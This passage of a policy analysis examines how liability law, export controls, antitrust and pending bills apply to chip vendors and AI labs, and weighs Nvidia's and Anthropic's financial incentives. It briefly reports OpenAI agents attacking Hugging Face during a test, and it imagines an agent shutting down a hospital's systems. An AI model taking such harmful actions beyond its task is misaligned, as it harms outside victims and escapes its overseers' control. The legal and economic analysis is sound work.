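None of them places a safety duty on a company for selling chips, either. The closest rule is in the EU Act, which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to help the system's maker comply. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, binds chip vendors, but it concerns security flaws like the one in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. That law doesn't cover what a customer's model does on a chip that works properly.

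### Suing a developer

Someone harmed by a model can also sue for negligence, which needs no special AI law. Hugging Face, for example, would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused damage of a kind that courts compensate. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, which would help to show a lack of care. Proving damage would be harder, because courts often refuse to compensate a purely financial loss and this one was small. Liability also depends on the victim choosing to sue, and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, will belong to one of OpenAI's investors if Nvidia completes its purchase of the company.

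Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

Under product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective but often doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered her claims.

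Criminal liability, which Huang has also mentioned, is less likely after an accident. The main American computer-crime statute punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack, so a prosecutor would have to attribute the agents' aims to the company, which has little precedent.

Some plaintiffs want courts to act before a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The proposed ban would cover any system more capable than each company's best current one, as Athrappully reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026). The suit does not name Nvidia or AMD. Google, which also sells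 chips, is a defendant because of its models.

The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say that they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that the state's supreme court accepted in 2023. Proving a danger that hasn't yet materialised is harder. The complaint quotes the companies' own leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a one-in-four chance that AI goes very badly. These quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger, but weaker evidence that the danger is as large as the leaders say.

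Governments are also using existing law. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

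Existing law reaches further than some of Huang's critics suggest, but it has a gap for the largest harms. The nonprofits' complaint cites a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic warned that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite. This is an admission by a developer that the damages might be more than anyone could pay, which is where liability deters least. It isn't a forecast, since companies list remote risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders. Existing law also now includes SB 53 and the AI Act, which regulate models and not only the products that contain them, so someone who wants governments to apply existing law is already accepting some regulation of models.

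### Export controls

Chip vendors also have strict duties, but these concern who gets the chips. American rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, and a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a vendor now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

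The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's peak speed and the length of the numbers it multiplies. Each of Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 chips counts for 15,832 units, so a data centre exceeds the threshold when it provides such companies with about 758 of them. A rack of 72 newer GB300 chips counts for 3,888,000 units, so it takes four racks to exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule therefore covers projects far smaller than the training run for Astra.

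A vendor can't avoid the rule by staying ignorant, because "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of a forbidden use. The vendor has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't or can't explain, the rule presumes that the vendor knows of a forbidden use unless the vendor resolves the doubt before shipping. These checks extend to the data centre's customers, but the smuggling that Huang described to the Senate took place one step beyond them.

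The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. Foreign data centres that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a challenge in court. The Commerce Department's export bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had apparently thought it needed that bill. The bureau now also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies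 that relied on its earlier advice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule's purpose is national security. The rule imposes no duty regarding how models behave, and it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. Nvidia would not violate it by supplying an American lab that trained a dangerous model in Texas, but might need a licence to supply a data centre in Kuala Lumpur that rents four racks to a Chinese weather service. The rule also repealed a control on exporting model weights, introduced in January 2025, that would have bound developers but that the government had already stopped enforcing.

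### Suing a chip maker

Suppose an AI agent running on Nvidia chips shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family would probably sue the developer first, but might add Nvidia, which has more money. The first obstacle to their claim against Nvidia would be the component rule, under which the maker of a sound component is usually not liable when somebody else builds it into a dangerous product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, stated this rule in its 1998 summary of product liability law.

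The chemical company DuPont benefited from this rule in the 1990s. Vitek, a small firm, had used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. Courts rejected the claims because Teflon was a sound material with many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. But the lawsuits were expensive even when the supplier won, and DuPont and others stopped selling materials to implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers so that patients could keep getting implants.

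There are two exceptions. A component maker is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. If the attacker had entered the hospital's systems through a flaw in Nvidia's own software, the family would have a much better case. The maker is also liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the product, and this makes the product defective. Technical advice alone isn't enough. Nvidia engineers who helped a lab to run its chips faster would probably fall outside this exception, while engineers who helped to design an agent's faulty safeguards might fall within it.

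The Character Technologies case involved the second exception. The judge also let the mother proceed against Google, on the theory that Google had helped build its technology into the chatbot. The case settled before that theory was tested at trial. The claim concerned Google's models much more than its chips, so it is a greater worry for a company that supplies both than for one that supplies only hardware.

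The family might argue instead that Nvidia aided wrongdoing. Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions make this difficult. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because Islamic State had used their platforms. The court held that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation, and that offering the same service to everyone while failing to remove terrorists isn't enough. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers. The court found that Mexico had shown at most that the makers were indifferent to the problem, and had not identified particular illegal sales that they helped to bring about.

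By the same reasoning, a vendor that merely knows some of its chips reach smugglers isn't helping them. But the *Taamneh* court left open that suppliers could be liable if they provide a service in an unusual way or sell especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice needed. A vendor that kept shipping to one large customer despite strong evidence of diversion would look more like that drug company. Both recent decisions interpreted federal statutes, so they don't settle every negligence claim under state law.

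A case in Texas concerns the negligence question. Five Ukrainians sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser over chips found in Russian weapons that had injured them or killed their relatives. They filed in a Dallas County court in December 2025, and the companies had the case moved to federal court, according to Novyny.LIVE. The Ukrainians argue that the companies knew, or should have foreseen, that intermediaries were passing chips to Russia. The companies reply that they had no part in the attacks and that Russia could legally buy many of the parts before 2022. They add that the plaintiffs haven't identified which part was in which missile, RBC-Ukraine reports.

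The judge dismissed the negligence claims on 1 July 2026 but gave the plaintiffs another chance to plead them (Brewer, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, 2026). He seemed doubtful at a hearing on 6 November, where he asked what duty the companies had under Texas law (Brewer, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*, 2026). Another group of Ukrainians has sued the networking company Ubiquiti in New York over equipment that Russian forces allegedly used to direct drones (Littler, *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*).

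The family in the hospital example might find it easier than the Ukrainians to prove which chips were used, because AI chips carry unique identifiers and usually stay in a data centre. But their case would be weaker in another respect. A missile needs its guidance chip to hit anything, whereas an agent's choice of target depends on its training and instructions, which the chip vendor did not provide.

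The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will make some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes a component's manufacturer liable if a defect in the component makes the whole product defective. That manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product. A victim could therefore sue Nvidia over a faulty chip or driver, but not merely because a badly trained model ran on a good chip.

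Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company like Hugging Face would have to sue under other laws. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity, so people harmed by a freely downloaded model may have nobody to sue under the directive except a company that built the model into a product.

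### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to imposing new duties on chip vendors, but these too concern exports. Three of the bills in the table are due to become part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | Main effect | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restricts remote access | Chip vendors and foreign data centres | Cleared on 3 December for the final defence bill; not yet law |
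| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Chip vendors | Same |
| Match Act | Restricts sales to China of machines for making chips | Toolmakers such as ASML | Same |
| FRONTIER Act | Puts independent assessors inside the largest labs | Developers | Revised outline published on 19 November; separate from the defence bill |

The AI Overwatch Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House version had nothing comparable, so negotiators had to agree on a joint text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed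 to include the three bills in that text, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it.

The length of the chip ban is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would be permanent, while Eastland, writing a few days later, gives a minimum of 18 months.

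Of the four bills, only the FRONTIER Act concerns how models behave, and it places no duty on chip vendors. Representative Lori Trahan's revised outline covers developers that have spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. Assessors would work on site with access to staff and internal models, so they could examine unreleased models like the OpenAI models in the July attack. If a developer didn't fix a serious problem, the Commerce Department could hold a hearing and then order it to act. One weakness is that developers would at first choose their own assessors, subject to independence standards.

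The outline would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not endorsed her changes. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, so she will probably have to introduce hers again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and he could veto the bill.

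### When rivals agree to be careful

Existing law can also make safety harder. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit, but not against any chip vendor. The suit alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the heads of the other three labs responded favourably in public. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

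American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but each may reach the same decision independently. Four chief executives praising an idea on the same day may not amount to an agreement, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than similar conduct to proceed. The labs face less legal risk when they ask for regulation, because the law protects joint lobbying. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to such requests.

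If the labs did make an agreement, safety might not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said it was for Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety in a particular industry. That precedent supports Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver. It also helps critics such as Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who called Amodei's plan a "cartel by any other name". Altman thinks the labs can begin working together without an exemption. He is probably right about sharing test results, but agreeing to a delay would be much riskier legally.

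Huang opposes both the waiver and new laws. Without either, a lab could slow down alone, but labs that agreed on a common pace would risk a lawsuit. That would matter for dangers caused by the pace of the whole industry, but not for a failure like the July attack.

### Nuclear suppliers, drug distributors and gun makers

Legislators have already had to decide how far suppliers should answer for the damage their customers do, and they have reached very different answers.

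Suppliers have the least liability under nuclear law. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator of a power station is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, and victims generally can't sue the companies that built the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and its total liability usually has a limit. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the suit in 2016 because Japanese law made only the operator liable.

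India made an exception in a 2010 law, which let a nuclear operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused an accident. Many Indians thought Union Carbide had paid far too little for the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. American and French companies were reluctant to sell reactors under the 2010 law, and none of their planned projects in India reached construction. India replaced the law in December 2025, and an operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or somebody caused the damage on purpose.

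India's experience suggests that suppliers may avoid a small market that exposes them to an enormous loss. A large market has more bargaining power, since Nvidia could hardly abandon the United States the way General Electric could avoid India. Channelling also works only if somebody can pay. American nuclear operators share a fund of about $16 billion, and the botnet that Amodei describes could do many times that much damage. No lab has to contribute to such a fund. An open-weight model may not even have an identifiable operator, because unlike a reactor it can be copied onto anyone's computer.

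Federal rules dating from the 1970s required US drug wholesalers to spot and report orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency. In 2016 a West Virginia newspaper revealed that wholesalers had sent nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people. The three largest distributors agreed in 2022 to a settlement of up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge ruled for the distributors in a West Virginia case that same year, but an appeals court revived the case in 2025.

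The wholesalers didn't make or prescribe the pills, but they could count them. This makes the opioid litigation the best of the three precedents for diversion, and the Ukrainians' lawyers also use it against the chip companies. A vendor that sees a new company order billions of dollars' worth of servers has the same kind of warning. But Kermit's pharmacy was easy to recognise as suspicious because doctors know roughly how many painkillers 400 people need, and nobody knows how many chips a fast-growing cloud provider normally needs. The precedent is also of little use for questions about a model's behaviour, since careless and careful labs place orders that look the same.

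In 2005, after dozens of cities had sued the American gun industry, Congress blocked most suits against makers and sellers over crimes committed with their guns, without requiring gun makers to pay for this protection. The law still allows suits over defective guns, against sellers who supply someone they know is likely to misuse a gun, and against companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the last exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and its insurers paid $73 million in 2022.

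Chip vendors have no such statute. The component rule protects them from many of the same claims, but courts can adjust that rule as they learn more about AI, whereas only Congress can repeal the gun law. Shielding chip vendors from these claims would also hurt victims less in some cases than the gun law does, because a murderer can seldom pay compensation, while an accident involving Nvidia's chips usually also involves a wealthy lab that designed the model and chose how to use it. The gun comparison is closer when someone diverts chips to a criminal group, because the group won't pay and a shield could leave its victims with no one else to sue.

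## What each side stands to gain or lose

Most of these laws would cost one side money and save or earn money for the other. Before asking whether an executive is sincere about such a law, it helps to work out what their company would say if it cared only about profit. A statement that fits this prediction may still be sincere, but one that contradicts it needs an explanation other than profit. The prediction should be based on the company's accounts, because one based on its speeches would always seem right.

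### Nvidia's sales and customers

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, or 93%. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Just over half of the revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Another $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to these smaller customers nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The hyperscalers still matter more, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon also design their own chips,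 which a bank or a hospital is unlikely to do, so Nvidia has good reason to want many buyers and not just a few large ones.

Nvidia had also committed to pay its suppliers $390 billion as of October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of long contracts for memory. Tom's Hardware reports that $203 billion of this falls due in Nvidia's next financial year. In a long slowdown, Nvidia would lose sales and still owe money for parts.

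Two figures are cited for Nvidia's Chinese business, and they measure different things. The larger, $7.9 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, covers customers headquartered in China and was about 8% of the $96.2 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for that quarter. The smaller, $2.4 billion for the quarter to October, covers sales to the region and was about 2% of revenue. If a Chinese company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, a count by headquarters includes them, but a count of sales to the region normally wouldn't. The gap between the two figures therefore isn't evidence that Nvidia lost two-thirds of its Chinese business in three months.

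The right figure depends on the policy. For a ban on shipping chips to China, the regional figure is closer to what Nvidia could lose. For the November rule on remote access, which concerns Chinese companies that use chips elsewhere, the headquarters figure is more relevant. Neither measures the sales Nvidia hopes to make if Washington relaxes its rules. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecast for the current quarter, so in opposing export limits it is mostly defending future sales.

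### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic began trading on the stock exchange on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. The $81 billion reported in headlines covered 980 million shares. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026), which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares privately. Earlier shareholders received only about $2 billion of the money from the public and private sales, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) shows, and Anthropic received the rest. At $83 a share, the company was valued at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims.

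Anthropic is much closer to breaking even than its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 suggests. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, $94.3 billion of that loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a larger debt as its own value rose. In the quarter to September, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, which was 47% more than in the quarter before.

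Anthropic's main financial danger is what it has agreed to spend. By the end of September, it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that it may have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price. Some press reports give lower totals, partly because Anthropic can get out of some contracts. For example, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that Anthropic could pay SpaceX's AI unit up to $120.5 billion by 2029 for the use of Nvidia chips, but can cancel with 90 days' notice from 2027. A $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs until 2036.

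At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a whole year, was $81 billion. The $895.4 billion is about 11 years of revenue at that pace. Anthropic must therefore grow quickly, and it grows by releasing new models. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers had moved from an older Claude to a newer one, and would otherwise have kept paying for the older one until a competitor offered something better, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months.

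In its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a share sale, Anthropic warns that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. It might also discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes. But Anthropic also says that failing to manage the risks would damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Even a company that cared only about profit would therefore spend money on safety, until customers, courts and regulators stopped rewarding it for spending more.

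thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also finds that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. This is the same process that Amodei wants labs to pace. The two positions are compatible if everybody slows down together, but Anthropic would find it very hard to slow down alone for long.

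OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares and has published no comparable accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors had last valued it at $852 billion. Like Anthropic, it sells access to closed models, so it probably has the same incentives, but outsiders can't yet tell how strong they are.

### Why cheap models suit a chip vendor

Nvidia earns money from almost any use of AI on its processors, no matter who trained the model. Economists call products that people use together complements. A seller of one gains when the other becomes cheaper, as a butter maker gains from cheap bread.

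Suppose a bank spends $100 on a closed model, of which $40 pays for chips and $60 goes to the lab. The bank then switches to a free open-weight model of the same quality that needs the same chips. It can now get the same work done for $40, or spend the full $100 on hardware and do two and a half times as much. The chip vendor does no worse in the first case and much better in the second, while the lab loses its whole $60 in both. (These figures are invented, and leave out electricity and staff.)

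Open-weight models are putting pressure on closed labs. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak, estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese lab Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's users spent. Customers seem to use open models for large amounts of routine work and pay Anthropic for harder tasks, so open-weight models limit what a closed lab can charge but have not yet replaced it.

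Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, estimates that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if use keeps growing at its current pace. Price cuts that worry a lab's shareholders might therefore not hurt a chip vendor's sales.

This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to release open-weight models and to buy Hugging Face. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that Nvidia presents the purchase as a way to make AI more open and accessible, and the purchase may well do that. But Nvidia wouldn't want open models to ruin the closed labs, which are among the largest users of its chips. Much of the money those labs spend on training comes from investors who expect closed models to be profitable. Nvidia would do best if Anthropic and OpenAI kept racing each other and thousands of smaller organisations ran the cheaper models that followed.

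### What a closed lab gains from rules and warnings

A rule with a fixed cost hurts small companies more than large ones. Suppose mandatory testing costs each developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's run rate, but 10% of the total for a lab with $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's proposal would exempt most start-ups, so Anthropic would gain an advantage mainly over medium-sized labs just above the threshold. It would gain little over Google, which can pay for testing even more easily.

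Export limits could help American labs because they make it harder for companies like Moonshot to train good, cheap models. They may also leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that it competes for computing power with much richer companies.

A reputation for safety can attract customers such as banks, which have a lot to lose from a careless supplier. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" That motive is plausible for some warnings about hacking, because a lab that describes how well its model breaks into computers is also advertising how well the model could test a customer's defences. It is much less plausible for warnings about extinction,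 because no lab sells a product to prevent it.

Warnings can also drive customers away. The analyst Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, lists ways an AI accident could cost Anthropic money, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower adoption and lost trust among business customers. A reputation for safety can cost it money too. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Government contracts bring in under 2% of its revenue, but Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

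### The price of a six-week delay

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what it would lose by releasing a model six weeks late. It would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, since customers could keep paying for the older models.

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Assume that it would keep rising by $10 billion a month if the new model came out on time, and would stay flat during a delay. Six weeks is 1.38 months, so by the end the run rate would be $13.8 billion lower than it should have been. The gap opens gradually and averages half of that, or $6.9 billion a year. Six weeks is 0.115 of a year, so the loss during the delay would be:

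6.9 × 0.115 ≈ $0.8 billion

How soon customers arrive after the model's release matters more. If they arrive immediately, Anthropic loses nothing further. If some have signed contracts with OpenAI and the gap lasts another six months, Anthropic loses a further 13.8 × 0.5 = $6.9 billion. The table also includes a milder assumption, that the new model accounts for only half of the growth.

| | Gap closes on release | Gap lasts another six months |
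|---|---|---|
| New model drives half of growth | $0.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| New model drives all growth | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |

The estimates range from about 0.5% to 9.5% of a year's revenue at the October pace. They may be too high, because October followed a slow summer and may have been an unusually good month. If normal growth is $5 billion a month, every figure in the table halves.

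The difference between the columns is roughly what a lab gains from having its rivals delay too. A customer can't leave for a better model if nobody has released one, so a joint delay would probably cost close to the lower figures. This supports the labs' claim that slowing down alone is much more expensive than slowing down together. The figures also show that a lab with over $100 billion in the bank can afford to wait six weeks by itself.

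Besides reducing sales, the delay might affect Anthropic's share price. If the price fell by 1%, shareholders would lose about $15 billion on paper, nearly twice the highest figure in the table. But the price might rise if investors thought the delay had prevented an expensive accident.

At its latest pace, Nvidia makes about $50 billion in data-centre sales every six weeks. One lab's delay would hardly affect those sales, because cloud providers order chips long in advance. If a slowdown across the industry led customers to postpone a tenth of those purchases, Nvidia would receive $5 billion later than planned, and would lose it only if the customers never made the purchases.

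### Companies that own shares in each other

The chip vendors are Anthropic's investors as well as its opponents. In the private sale in November, Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, AMD $2.5 billion, and Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each. An arm of TSMC bought the remaining $500 million. Google has the most complicated position because it competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and is due to receive $111 billion from it for cloud computing.

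Nvidia will gain if Anthropic does well, but these shares generally carry no votes, so it can't use them to make Anthropic safer. The investment is also too small to persuade Nvidia to adopt Anthropic's views on policy. At $83 a share, $10 billion buys less than 1% of Anthropic. If new rules reduced Nvidia's data-centre sales by 10% for a single quarter, it would lose $10.8 billion in revenue, more than it paid for the shares. When Nvidia reinstated Huang in November, Anthropic's shares fell while other technology shares rose, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*. This suggests that investors still see the two companies' interests as partly opposed, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

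Critics call this kind of investment circular finance. In the simplest version, Nvidia pays a lab $10 billion for shares, the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports $10 billion in revenue. Nvidia funded the purchase, but the revenue looks like demand from an independent customer.

Huang replies that Nvidia's investments are tiny compared with the sales that follow. "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in," he told the Goldman Sachs conference. For Anthropic, the ratio looks more like 20 to one. It has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI unit up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also agreed to pay the cloud providers Nscale and Lambda up to $86 billion. These deals, all for the use of Nvidia chips, total up to $206.5 billion, against Nvidia's $10 billion investment. Some of this rent will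 pay for buildings and electricity, and Anthropic may cancel part of it. Still, Huang is right about the main point, because Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and didn't need Nvidia's money to rent chips.

His reply doesn't deal with what happens if AI disappoints investors. Nvidia would then sell less to Anthropic, and its shares in Anthropic would lose value at the same time. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" across the industry, in which share prices fall, companies struggle to repay their debts, and suppliers don't receive the revenue they were counting on.

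Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it stopped selling chips to either company for being irresponsible, it would lose a customer and damage its own investment. This makes Nvidia a poor judge of when to stop sales, which is another reason to leave that decision to a regulator.

### Predictions for six policies

The table compares the positions each side would take if it cared only about profit with those its leaders have taken. A "closed lab" is a developer that keeps its weights private and sells access, as Anthropic and OpenAI mainly do.

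| Policy | Profit predicts for Nvidia | Nvidia's stance | Profit predicts for a closed lab | The labs' stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Mildly against, since it may slow customers down | Huang accepts outside auditors but wants no new laws | Unclear | Anthropic in favour, with a government power to block models; OpenAI prefers commitments among labs |
| A slowdown | Against | Against | Against slowing alone; unclear if rivals slow too | Anthropic wants a slower pace for all and rejects a full pause; OpenAI wants limits on capability that all leading labs accept |
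| Chip export limits | Against | Against stricter limits, but promises to comply | In favour | Both in favour |
| Location verification | Against, unless it leads to more exports or prevents a harsher rule | Opposes shut-off switches; now requires monitoring at overseas neoclouds | Mildly in favour | Both support export bills but seldom stress verification |
| Limits on open weights | Against | Against | In favour | Amodei warns of misuse; OpenAI has released some open-weight models |
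| Stricter liability | Unclear | Wants existing liability applied to labs | Against | Amodei opposes weakening liability; officials say unnamed AI firms asked for shields |

The positions Huang and Amodei take match what their shareholders would want most closely on export limits and open weights, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether either man is sincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book", meaning that he argues for what profits his company, but that he is also a genuine believer in technology. Amodei, too, can argue for what profits his company and believe what he says.

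OpenAI fits the prediction about open weights less well, because it has released the weights of some models. But a lab can profit by giving away a weaker model to attract developers and charging for its best one, so this isn't much of a sacrifice.

Liability is the clearest mismatch between Amodei's position and Anthropic's financial interest. A lab that cared only about profit would want protection from lawsuits, and Anthropic has more reason than most to want it, since it has enough money to be worth suing. Full liability weighs most heavily on rich labs, because poorer ones can't pay damages beyond what they own (the judgment-proof problem). This weakens the suspicion that Amodei accepts liability because poorer rivals couldn't survive it. The mismatch is still limited, because he has asked Congress not to weaken liability, which is a smaller request than making it stricter.

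How liability affects a chip vendor depends on who pays. A law that made labs pay for every accident and protected their suppliers would suit Nvidia, unless the damages were so large that labs bought fewer chips. A law that let victims sue vendors too would be much worse for it. Huang's view that existing liability should deter careless labs is compatible with Nvidia's interests, since existing law rarely makes the maker of a non-defective component pay.

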